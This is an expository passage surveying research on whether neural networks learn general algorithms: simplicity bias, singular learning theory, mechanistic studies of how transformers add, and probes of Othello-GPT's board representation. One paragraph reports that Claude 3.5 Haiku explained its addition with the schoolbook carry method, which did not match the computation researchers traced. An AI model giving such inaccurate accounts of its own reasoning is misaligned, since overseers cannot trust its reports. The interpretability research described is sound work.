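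In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether the bias towards simplicity helps a network generalize by varying the bias's strength. They used units whose bias weakens as the random starting weights get larger. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the stronger bias did much better on the test. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance.

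Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times likelier than average. That still wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 60 are collectively about a million times likelier than functions of complexity 20.

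Valle Pérez and colleagues extended the argument from random weights to trained ones by assuming that training picks almost evenly from all the weight settings that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues cite a comparison across several datasets and network designs that found this assumption roughly right. The experiments give good reason to think that common networks favour simple functions, at least when "simple" means that a function's list of outputs compresses well.

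### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which gives a more general account of how error and complexity trade off. The theory starts from the number of weight settings that do nearly as well as the best one.

Suppose a network has two weights and an error of w₁² + w₂². The settings with an error of at most 0.0001 form a disc of radius 0.01, with an area of about 0.0003. If the second weight has no effect, the error is w₁², and the settings within the same limit form a strip 0.02 wide. If the second weight can range from −1 to 1, the strip's area is 0.04, more than 100 times larger than the disc's. Making the error limit 100 times stricter shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by a factor of only 10.

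The theory describes this shrinkage with a number λ, the learning coefficient. For an error limit of ε, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The disc has λ = 1 and the strip has λ = ½. If all d weights matter independently, λ = d/2. In a neural network, many changes to the weights cancel out or make no difference, so λ is usually smaller.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, use Watanabe's formula to compare solutions:

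Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, w* is the weight setting of a particular solution, and Lₙ(w*) is that solution's average error per example. The free energy Fₙ combines error and complexity. The formula describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it with each example. The probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−Fₙ), so a lower free energy means a higher probability.

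Suppose that a rough rule has an average error of 0.1 and λ = 5, while an exact rule has no error and λ = 50. Their free energies are:

| Training examples | Rough rule | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 135 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 461 |

The rough rule has the lower total penalty until there are about 3,700 examples. After that it loses its advantage, because its penalty for error grows in proportion to n while the penalty for complexity grows only with log n. Murfet and Troiani warn that limited data can favor a simple but wrong program in this way. A learner can then switch from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate.

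The link to description length is quite direct. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, λ log n is the leading term in the extra message length needed to communicate data to someone who doesn't already know the best model. They also tested the idea on language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion weights, rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the error rose by a fixed amount. Over much of training, the precision a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated λ. They caution that their estimates depend on the method's settings and probably differ from the true values. A model that tolerates rounding has redundant weights, but that doesn't show that it contains a short program.

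λ can also differ between two programs that compute the same function. Murfet and Troiani showed this for Turing machines, which are simple idealized computers, by allowing small random errors in reading the program. One machine checked whether a short string contained the letter A. Of 30 independent ways to disturb its program slightly, only four had an appreciable effect on its accuracy. A machine that corrects its own errors can also have a low λ, even if the correction takes extra instructions. The theory therefore favours programs that tolerate small disturbances, which are not always the shortest ones.

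This partly answers Furman's question about how a learner could be sensitive to a program and not just its outputs. But gradient descent, unlike a Bayesian learner, follows one path through the weights and may never reach the region the formula favours.

### Short in which language?

Length depends on the language. In Python, a+b takes three characters, while Kripke's quus function takes 25:

```
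a+b if max(a,b)<57 else 5
```

The difference is 176 bits, so a learner that uses Solomonoff's weights and is given only small sums will predict that addition continues. But in a language with quus built in and no plus sign, quus could have the shorter program. The usual reply is that a program can include a translator between languages, so lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. This reply is good when there is a lot of data, but with a handful of examples the translator can be longer than everything else.

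In singular learning theory, the choice of computer has a similar effect. Murfet and Troiani imagine a computer that recognizes part of a program and looks up that part's result instead of running it. The structure of the skipped part then has no effect on λ. They doubt that any choice of computer is uniquely correct.

A network's design plays the role of the programming language, and different designs favour different functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that untrained networks strongly favour smooth, compressible functions if their units replace negative totals with zero. Networks with some other units can favour much more complicated functions, especially when the networks are deep or have large weights.

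They then trained networks to add several whole numbers, divide the total by M, and report whether the remainder was at most M/2. The standard network learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other units learned all three versions when suitably tuned. Changing 10 to 4 shortens the written rule by one character but makes the function harder for a standard network, because the answer alternates more rapidly as the total increases.

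This is a serious problem for the claim that training finds short programs, if "short" has its ordinary meaning. Redefining a short program as whatever a network finds easily would make the claim true but empty. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that common network designs favour certain kinds of simplicity, which often suit real data. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for better unit functions task by task. The best ones for images were almost identical to the standard ones, but on several other tasks, units that favour more complex functions did better.

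### Shortcut learning

Even a learner that always prefers the shortest program can choose the wrong one. Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A program that checks the colour of the ground fits all the labels and is much shorter than one that recognizes the animals, so Solomonoff induction would favour it too. Relying on a simple feature that happens to go with the right answer in the training data is called shortcut learning.

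*Neural Redshift* includes an experiment of this kind. The inputs were handwritten digits next to a band of colour, and in training the correct output rose with both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. A network could therefore do well by using either. In the tests, the researchers randomized one and kept the other informative. Networks with a strong bias towards simple functions relied on the colour. Networks with a moderate bias read the digits better than those with a stronger or weaker one.

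With more varied data, a shortcut needs more exceptions and can stop being the shorter program. Suppose the colour rule takes 100 bits, a program that recognizes cows takes 10,000, and each cow on a beach adds a 20-bit exception to the colour rule. The colour rule then stops being shorter at 495 exceptions. These numbers are invented, but they show why a few unusual photographs may not be enough to remove the shortcut's advantage.

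### Simple functions and composed steps

Furman's hypothesis is about how a network computes its answers, but much of the evidence for simplicity bias is only about the answers. The list of all sums modulo 113 has the same 464-bit description whether a network calculates each sum or stores all 12,769. Valle Pérez et al. and Mingard et al. measured the complexity of outputs, so we can't tell from their results whether a network calculates its answers or stores them. Their smallest functions had only 128 possible inputs, few enough to store every answer in a table.

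The learning coefficient, λ, is more informative because it depends on the weights. But λ can be low because the network has unused units as well as because it has learned a compact procedure. A network can also compute a simple function using a fractured representation, in which disconnected pieces handle different cases of the same rule. Researchers need to intervene on the network to distinguish these possibilities.

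## Arithmetic: which method networks use to add

Addition is a good subject for interventions because anyone can check the answers and several different procedures produce them. The clearest results come from small networks that learned clock arithmetic, such as the earlier example of addition modulo 113. Language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text, have been harder to interpret.

### Grokking

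In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the blanks in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. The networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer combines layers of ordinary units with a mechanism called attention, which copies information from one position in the input to another. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the equations.

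In one run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on that half then rose and was close to perfect after about a million steps. Anyone who tested the network at step 50,000 would have concluded that it had only memorized its examples. The researchers named this delayed generalization "grokking".

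Performance on the test examples lags behind performance on the training examples mainly when the training examples are barely sufficient. With more of the table, the two improve at about the same time. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also helps. On one task it more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the alternatives.

On some tables, the networks did not generalize. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized the training examples, even when those made up 95% of the table. The formula is only a few characters longer than x + y, so this is another short program that training failed to find, at least within the 100,000 steps the researchers allowed.

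### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 and found from its weights that it turns numbers into angles.

The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. To add 7 and 8, turn them into 210° and 240°. The angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it needs a few more steps:

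1. Look up the cosine and sine for each number. For 7 they are −0.87 and −0.5, and for 8 they are −0.5 and −0.87.
2. Combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
   The results are 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90°.
3. Give each possible answer c, with angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

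On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. The network solves this by using several clocks that run at different speeds. The score for c is a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Increasing a number by 1 moves the hand of clock k by k/113 of a full turn. If all five clocks counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its two neighbours about −2.

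This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, but interventions provide stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas, each built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. The error rose by only 3%, and accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. Removing the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the units' output raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers (4.73).

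The network therefore does well on all three tests of whether it has a rule, though the test of generalization is limited. It generalizes to the 70% of the table it never saw, but nobody can test it on larger numbers because it has no symbols for numbers above 112.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the method's development by removing the five frequencies at each stage and measuring how much the network's performance on its *training* examples fell. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it hardly fell, since the network was memorizing. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing the frequencies reduced training performance more and more, although test performance stayed flat. The test score jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized answers in favour of a method that needed smaller weights. So the network contained both a table of answers and an algorithm for thousands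 of passes, and the sudden improvement came from a gradual change. In these experiments, networks without weight decay or a similar penalty never grokked. However, Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so weight decay can't be the only possible cause of grokking.

### A second method for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in a network's design can lead to a different method. They trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. In another network, they fixed the attention so that it couldn't respond to the input. This network used a different method, because the Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which is harder without attention that responds to the input.

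The network averaged the two numbers' positions, which gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225°, as does the one between 5 and 10. The point halfway between 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. All three pairs add up to 3 on this clock, and every pair that does so has its halfway point on the same line through the centre. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the point is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

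This method has a weakness that the Clock doesn't. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the circle, and so is the one between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite also give a weak signal. In the Pizza formula, the Clock's score is multiplied by a factor that depends on the angle between the two numbers:

|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C).

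The factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8, 0.26 for 5 and 10, and 0 for 1 and 7. The second network's scores followed this pattern. When one circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. The Clock network got every sum right with three circles.

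Both methods are general procedures, not lookup tables. The two networks had the same training examples and gave the same answers, so their outputs alone wouldn't have shown that they used different methods. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that didn't arrange the numbers in a circle. A network may well learn an algorithm during training, but knowing the task isn't enough to predict which one.

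A general method can also look disorderly if researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Multiplication modulo a prime seemed to require every available frequency, which suggested a less orderly method than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to the order of the numbers. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting with 3⁰. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, or 5. With the numbers ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies were left, which showed that the network was multiplying by adding exponents on a clock.

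### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for an algorithm in four language models trained on general text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens. The researchers used problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number, including the answer, was a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer at once.

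The researchers swapped internal activity between problems to find which parts of the model affected its answers. A few attention components copied the numbers to the end of the problem, and later layers built up the answer. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on a measure based on the correct answer's score. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough.

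Most of these units responded to simple patterns:

| Type of unit | Example of when it is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same, so subtraction gives 0 |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

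Each unit raises the scores of some answers a little, and together these small increases can single out the correct one. For 226 − 68, suppose one unit favours results between 150 and 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both favour 158, 168 and 178. Of these, the third favours only 158, the correct answer.

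An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the most important units to at least one type. When the researchers switched off all units of one type, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Accuracy fell further when they switched off units of several types that applied to the same problem. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

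Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorization. The interventions are convincing evidence that the units matter, but the conclusion that there is no algorithm is weaker, because a list of when units are active doesn't explain how the model computes that 226 − 68 lies between 150 and 180. The model's errors also look more like the result of an imprecise calculation than of missing rules. If some heuristics were missing, the problems the model got wrong should have had fewer matching units. They had more on average, but those units gave the right answer slightly less support.

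### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98% right, respectively.

Inside the models, the numbers lay on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a straight line that tracks size. A circle stretched along a line makes a helix. The circle that repeats every 10 records the last digit, so 6, 16 and 26 share a position. On this circle, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after a full turn, the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

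The circle for 100 would be enough if the model could read it exactly. But 94 and 96 are only 3.6° from 95 on that circle, so a little noise could change the answer. They are 36° from 95 on the circle for 10, and opposite it on the circle for 2.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's representation of a number with one computed from a nine-component formula, with one component for the line and two for each circle. This had about 86% as much effect on the right answer's score as the original representation. A standard nine-component summary of the same data had 73% as much effect, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had none. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, including division by 5, so the models' representation of numbers probably includes more than the helix.

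In GPT-J, a group of middle layers built a helix for the sum, and later layers turned it into an answer. There is therefore good evidence for what the model represents before and after the addition. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and they point out that Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate the corresponding step in the small network either. A bag of heuristics could be performing that step.

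### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other used what amounts to a memorized table of one-digit sums to get a last digit of 5 from 6 and 9. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

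This works only if the rough path is accurate to within 5. An estimate of 89 would have given 85. The table needs only 100 entries to cover the last digit of any sum, and people use the same table when they add on paper.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. A model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training text, and nothing in training forces its own explanations to match the calculation it performs. Its account of its method is therefore poor evidence for either side of the dispute.

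The component for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that contained no sums. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is close to what Gareth Evans asked for, because one internal state explains success on many seemingly unrelated tasks.

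### One mechanism at two levels

These accounts overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. A unit that is active for even results carries the same information as a circle that repeats every 2. Claude's last-digit path corresponds to the circle for 10, and its rough path corresponds to the line or the circle for 100. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites both the heuristics and the helix as cases where large models use several circles at once, as the small networks do.

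The most direct evidence comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, which might suggest that it adds on a 12-month clock. When they copied the relevant internal state into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

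Much of the addition depended on 28 units in one layer, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other units in the layer left accuracy at 86%.

These units fall into groups whose responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, though each unit looks like a heuristic on its own. One, for example, responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. The outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points at the sum's position on the corresponding circle. For 18 + 4, the arrow for the circle of 10 points at 2. Switching off just the two units for odd and even made the model favour neighbouring answers that were odd instead of even, or the reverse, as expected if it uses the circles to add.

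In this model, then, the single units are heuristics that together do trigonometry. Nikankin and colleagues were right about the parts but went too far in calling the heuristics unrelated. Whether the whole counts as an algorithm depends on how many mistakes one allows. The same units also work for months, weekdays and hours, so the model isn't using a table of sums. But the procedure is imperfect, and the model often goes wrong when it converts a sum into a month, a step Feucht and colleagues didn't study. On month questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the swaps showed that it had the right sum internally.

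They caution that other models may work differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found repeating number patterns in many language models, but whether the patterns appeared in networks trained only on addition depended on how the text was divided into tokens. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Baeumel and colleagues in which models used separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when they read a three-digit number as one token.

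### Long numbers

Small networks can learn to carry when adding longer numbers. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers. There are ten billion such problems, too many for the network to store in a table. It learned to add pairs of digits, detect carries and pass them along. It learned the last digit fastest, since that digit needs no carry. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, analyzed a network that added six-digit numbers and copied its weights into a larger one. After more training, mostly on subtraction, the larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

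The format of the answer can affect which method a network learns as much as the task does. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained to multiply developed an explicit carry when each digit of the answer had a space before it, and that the network used the space to hold the carry. The paper suggests that large language models lack a systematic carry because their training text never required them to develop one.

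A language model that answers directly has an extra difficulty, because it writes the leftmost digit first, before it has worked through the columns on the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. A smaller example is 123 + 392 + 136. The columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. To get the hundreds digit, the model needs to know how much the other two columns contribute:

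14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

The whole-number part, 1, is the carry, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal states were arranged according to this running total. They propose that the model estimates the total with some noise and then rounds it down. A small error doesn't change the carry when the total is 1.51, but when the total is 0.98, it can push the estimate past 1 and create a false carry, making the digit too high by one. The model's mistakes did tend to be off by one and to occur when the total was near a whole number. Simple probes could often recover the correct digit from the model's internal state even when it wrote the wrong one.

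This is a good example of what critics mean when they say a network approximates a rule. The formula for the carry is exact, but the model applies it to a noisy quantity, whereas the schoolbook method uses a digit that is 0, 1 or 2.

Writing out the steps largely avoids the problem. If a model adds the columns from right to left and writes down each carry, it can read the carry back as a symbol instead of estimating it. Each step is then a small sum, which the network may still do with circles, while the written text follows the schoolbook algorithm. Mistakes can still build up, so a model that gets each column right 99.9% of the time will get about 99% of ten-column sums right. None of these studies examined the internal workings of the largest models of late 2026, and the direct answers of a four-billion-weight model are a poor guide to what a larger one can do when it writes out its work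 or runs a program.

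## Othello: whether a network that predicts legal moves represents the board

In Othello, the legal moves depend on the board position, which a list of past moves doesn't show directly. A network that predicts legal moves from such a list must either compute the position or use some other method.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

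In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 moves, such as F4, and the network had to predict the next one. It never received the rules, the board or the colours of the discs. Each square had an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn only from the games that B4 is next to C4. Because the moves were random, the network could learn which moves were legal but not any strategy.

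On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues removed every training game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. A network trained on the remaining games made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

Legal moves alone can be weak evidence that a network tracks the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A move is legal if the column isn't full, so a program that picks columns at random plays legally more than 99% of the time without keeping track of anything. Random moves are illegal much more often in Othello, but the example shows why researchers also looked inside the network.

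### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a layer's 512 numbers for each of the three answers and picks the one with the largest sum. These probes misclassified more than 20% of squares in every layer. Non-linear probes, which were small two-layer networks, misclassified as few as 1.7%.

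*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a non-linear probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network. Li and colleagues had partly addressed this by testing the same kind of probe on an untrained network. It got about 26% of squares wrong, so it couldn't work out the board from just any record of the moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of the remaining doubt by changing the question. They trained linear probes to report whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In the best layer for each method, the results were:

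| Method | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Always guess the square's most common state at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The linear probes for black and white did badly for the same reason that a single perceptron unit can't compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on". A disc is black if it is mine and black is about to move, or if it is yours and white is about to move. No weighted sum of "is it mine?" and "is black about to move?" can separate black discs from white ones.

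The linear result matters because a weighted sum can compute very little, so the network must have done nearly all the computation. Units in the next layer also start by taking weighted sums, so they can use information in this form directly. The earlier failure of linear probes is also a reason to be cautious about negative results. Those probes failed because the researchers looked for the colours that people see on a board, while the network used a different description of the same position.

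High accuracy could still come mostly from easy squares. A square stays occupied once someone has played there, so a system that remembered who played where and ignored every flip would get many squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used such a system as its baseline. The linear probe for mine and yours closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network's representation clearly includes the flips.

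### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses this representation, Li and colleagues changed its internal numbers until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every legal move it left out and every illegal one it included. By this standard, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

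They also tried 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most impressive result in the paper because the training data can't have included a sequence of moves leading to such a board. The part of the network that turns the board into predictions must therefore respond to the squares themselves, not only to familiar sequences of moves.

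Li and colleagues needed repeated small adjustments to make each edit. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding a single list of numbers, the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", to the network's internal state at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

The network could have a second copy of the board elsewhere. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the directions that their linear probes used in one layer and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three answers, so at least that layer had no second copy that a linear probe could read.

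### Other games and other networks

If the representation describes a board, it shouldn't depend on what the squares are called. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on a mixture of ordinary games and games with the squares' symbols scrambled. The network's representations of the two kinds of game looked unrelated, but a single rotation made them almost identical. When the researchers gave the network an ordinary game and applied such a rotation partway through, it predicted the right moves in the scrambled symbols almost perfectly.

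They also trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in the variant nearly as well as a probe trained on the variant itself. The network used largely the same representation for both games and separated them where the rules differed.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure within the board representation. An ordinary linear probe has 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Their probe instead combines a vector for the square with a vector for the state, so "mine" has the same vector on every square. It also reached 99% accuracy and worked for editing, with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304.

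That saving shrinks to about 14% when the new probe is compared with a linear probe that has no redundant numbers. Only the differences between the three sums affect a linear probe's answer, so two directions per square, or 65,536 numbers, would be enough. The new probe shows that researchers can describe the network's board as squares combined with states, but it is weak evidence that the network works that way.

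*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested whether the original result was specific to one network by training seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on the same games. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but when asked for two moves in a row, the models made errors about 3 to 6% of the time.

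Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's internal states to another's. After mapping, the similarity between models ranged from 69% to 97%. This seems to be weaker evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. The models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal predictions about 27 to 38% of the time on random games. Models can resemble each other because they share a partial or mistaken solution, so similarity doesn't show that any of them represents the board correctly. The study's better evidence is that seven quite different models all learned to predict legal moves.

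### When the training games are too similar

The results depend heavily on the training data. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games between people, mostly from championships. This network predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and even the best non-linear probes got more than 9% of squares wrong.

Vafa and colleagues tested such networks more strictly in 2024. Different move orders can lead to the same board, and the same continuations should then be legal. The championship network often failed this test, accepting a move after one sequence and rejecting it after another. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games had neither problem. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain many regularities that help prediction but fail when someone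 plays badly. Random games offer fewer such shortcuts, and the network trained on them also had far more games to learn from.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a trained network carries over to a new task. They gave each board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that reached the same board. Its labels for such games agreed only weakly. The network tended to group positions by their legal next moves, even when the boards differed.

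This is compatible with the probing results, because a network can compute the board as an intermediate step without relying on it by default when learning something new. The network's original task was to list legal moves, so its later layers can discard any difference between boards that doesn't affect the list.

### How the network updates the board

A person would find the position by replaying the game, placing one disc at a time and flipping the trapped ones. Othello-GPT can't do this because it has eight layers for up to 60 moves, and replaying a game one move at a time would take about one layer per move, as Nanda and colleagues point out.

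Finding the empty squares doesn't require replaying the game, because a square outside the centre is empty if nobody has played there. Attention in the first layer can copy the earlier moves to the current position in the sequence, and after that step a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Working out who owns each disc is harder, because a disc can change hands many times.

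In 2024, researchers worked out what one unit in an early layer contributes. Singh and colleagues give its rule as follows:

If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, change B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

These four squares lie in a line. If the opponent has just played A4 and already has a disc on D4, any of the current player's discs on B4 and C4 flip, and the rule gives the right answer. But suppose the opponent's move trapped discs in another direction, B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the current player, and E4 is empty. Then nothing on this line flips, but the rule pushes the network towards the wrong answer for all three squares, and other units have to outweigh it. The unit's rule is therefore a heuristic, like those of the units in language models that favour answers within a certain range.

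To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree for each unit to predict its activity from the state of the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. They limited each tree to four successive yes-or-no tests. In one layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity (an R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 units. A typical rule in the later layers is that a certain square is empty, the next square along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds a disc of the player to move, which makes a move to the empty square legal.

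The other 1,135 units in the layer didn't fit this description well. Some may follow rules too long for the trees. For example, a move that traps three discs depends on five squares, one more than a tree with four questions can check. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence of circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which trees for single units would miss.

They tested the rules by switching units off. For each playable square, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the units whose rules matched one of the lines, then compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the other did. These are the results for the 48 playable squares outside the central 4 by 4 area:

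| Effect on the move's probability | Legal through the matching line | Legal through the other line |
|---|---|---|
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The units clearly do something close to what their rules describe, since removing them most harms the network's predictions of the matching moves. But about two-thirds of those moves still kept at least a tenth of their probability, so other parts of the network must also help predict them.

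The network may not always need the full board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board did. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method often works. Editing the network's internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network combines several methods.

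The network's errors also look like those of a collection of heuristics. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% near the end, even though its top choice is nearly always legal. A player with no legal move must pass, but the list of moves doesn't record passes. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that illegal predictions are more than 20 times as common after a pass as overall. One likely reason is that some attention components treat alternate moves as the current player's, which is wrong once someone has passed.

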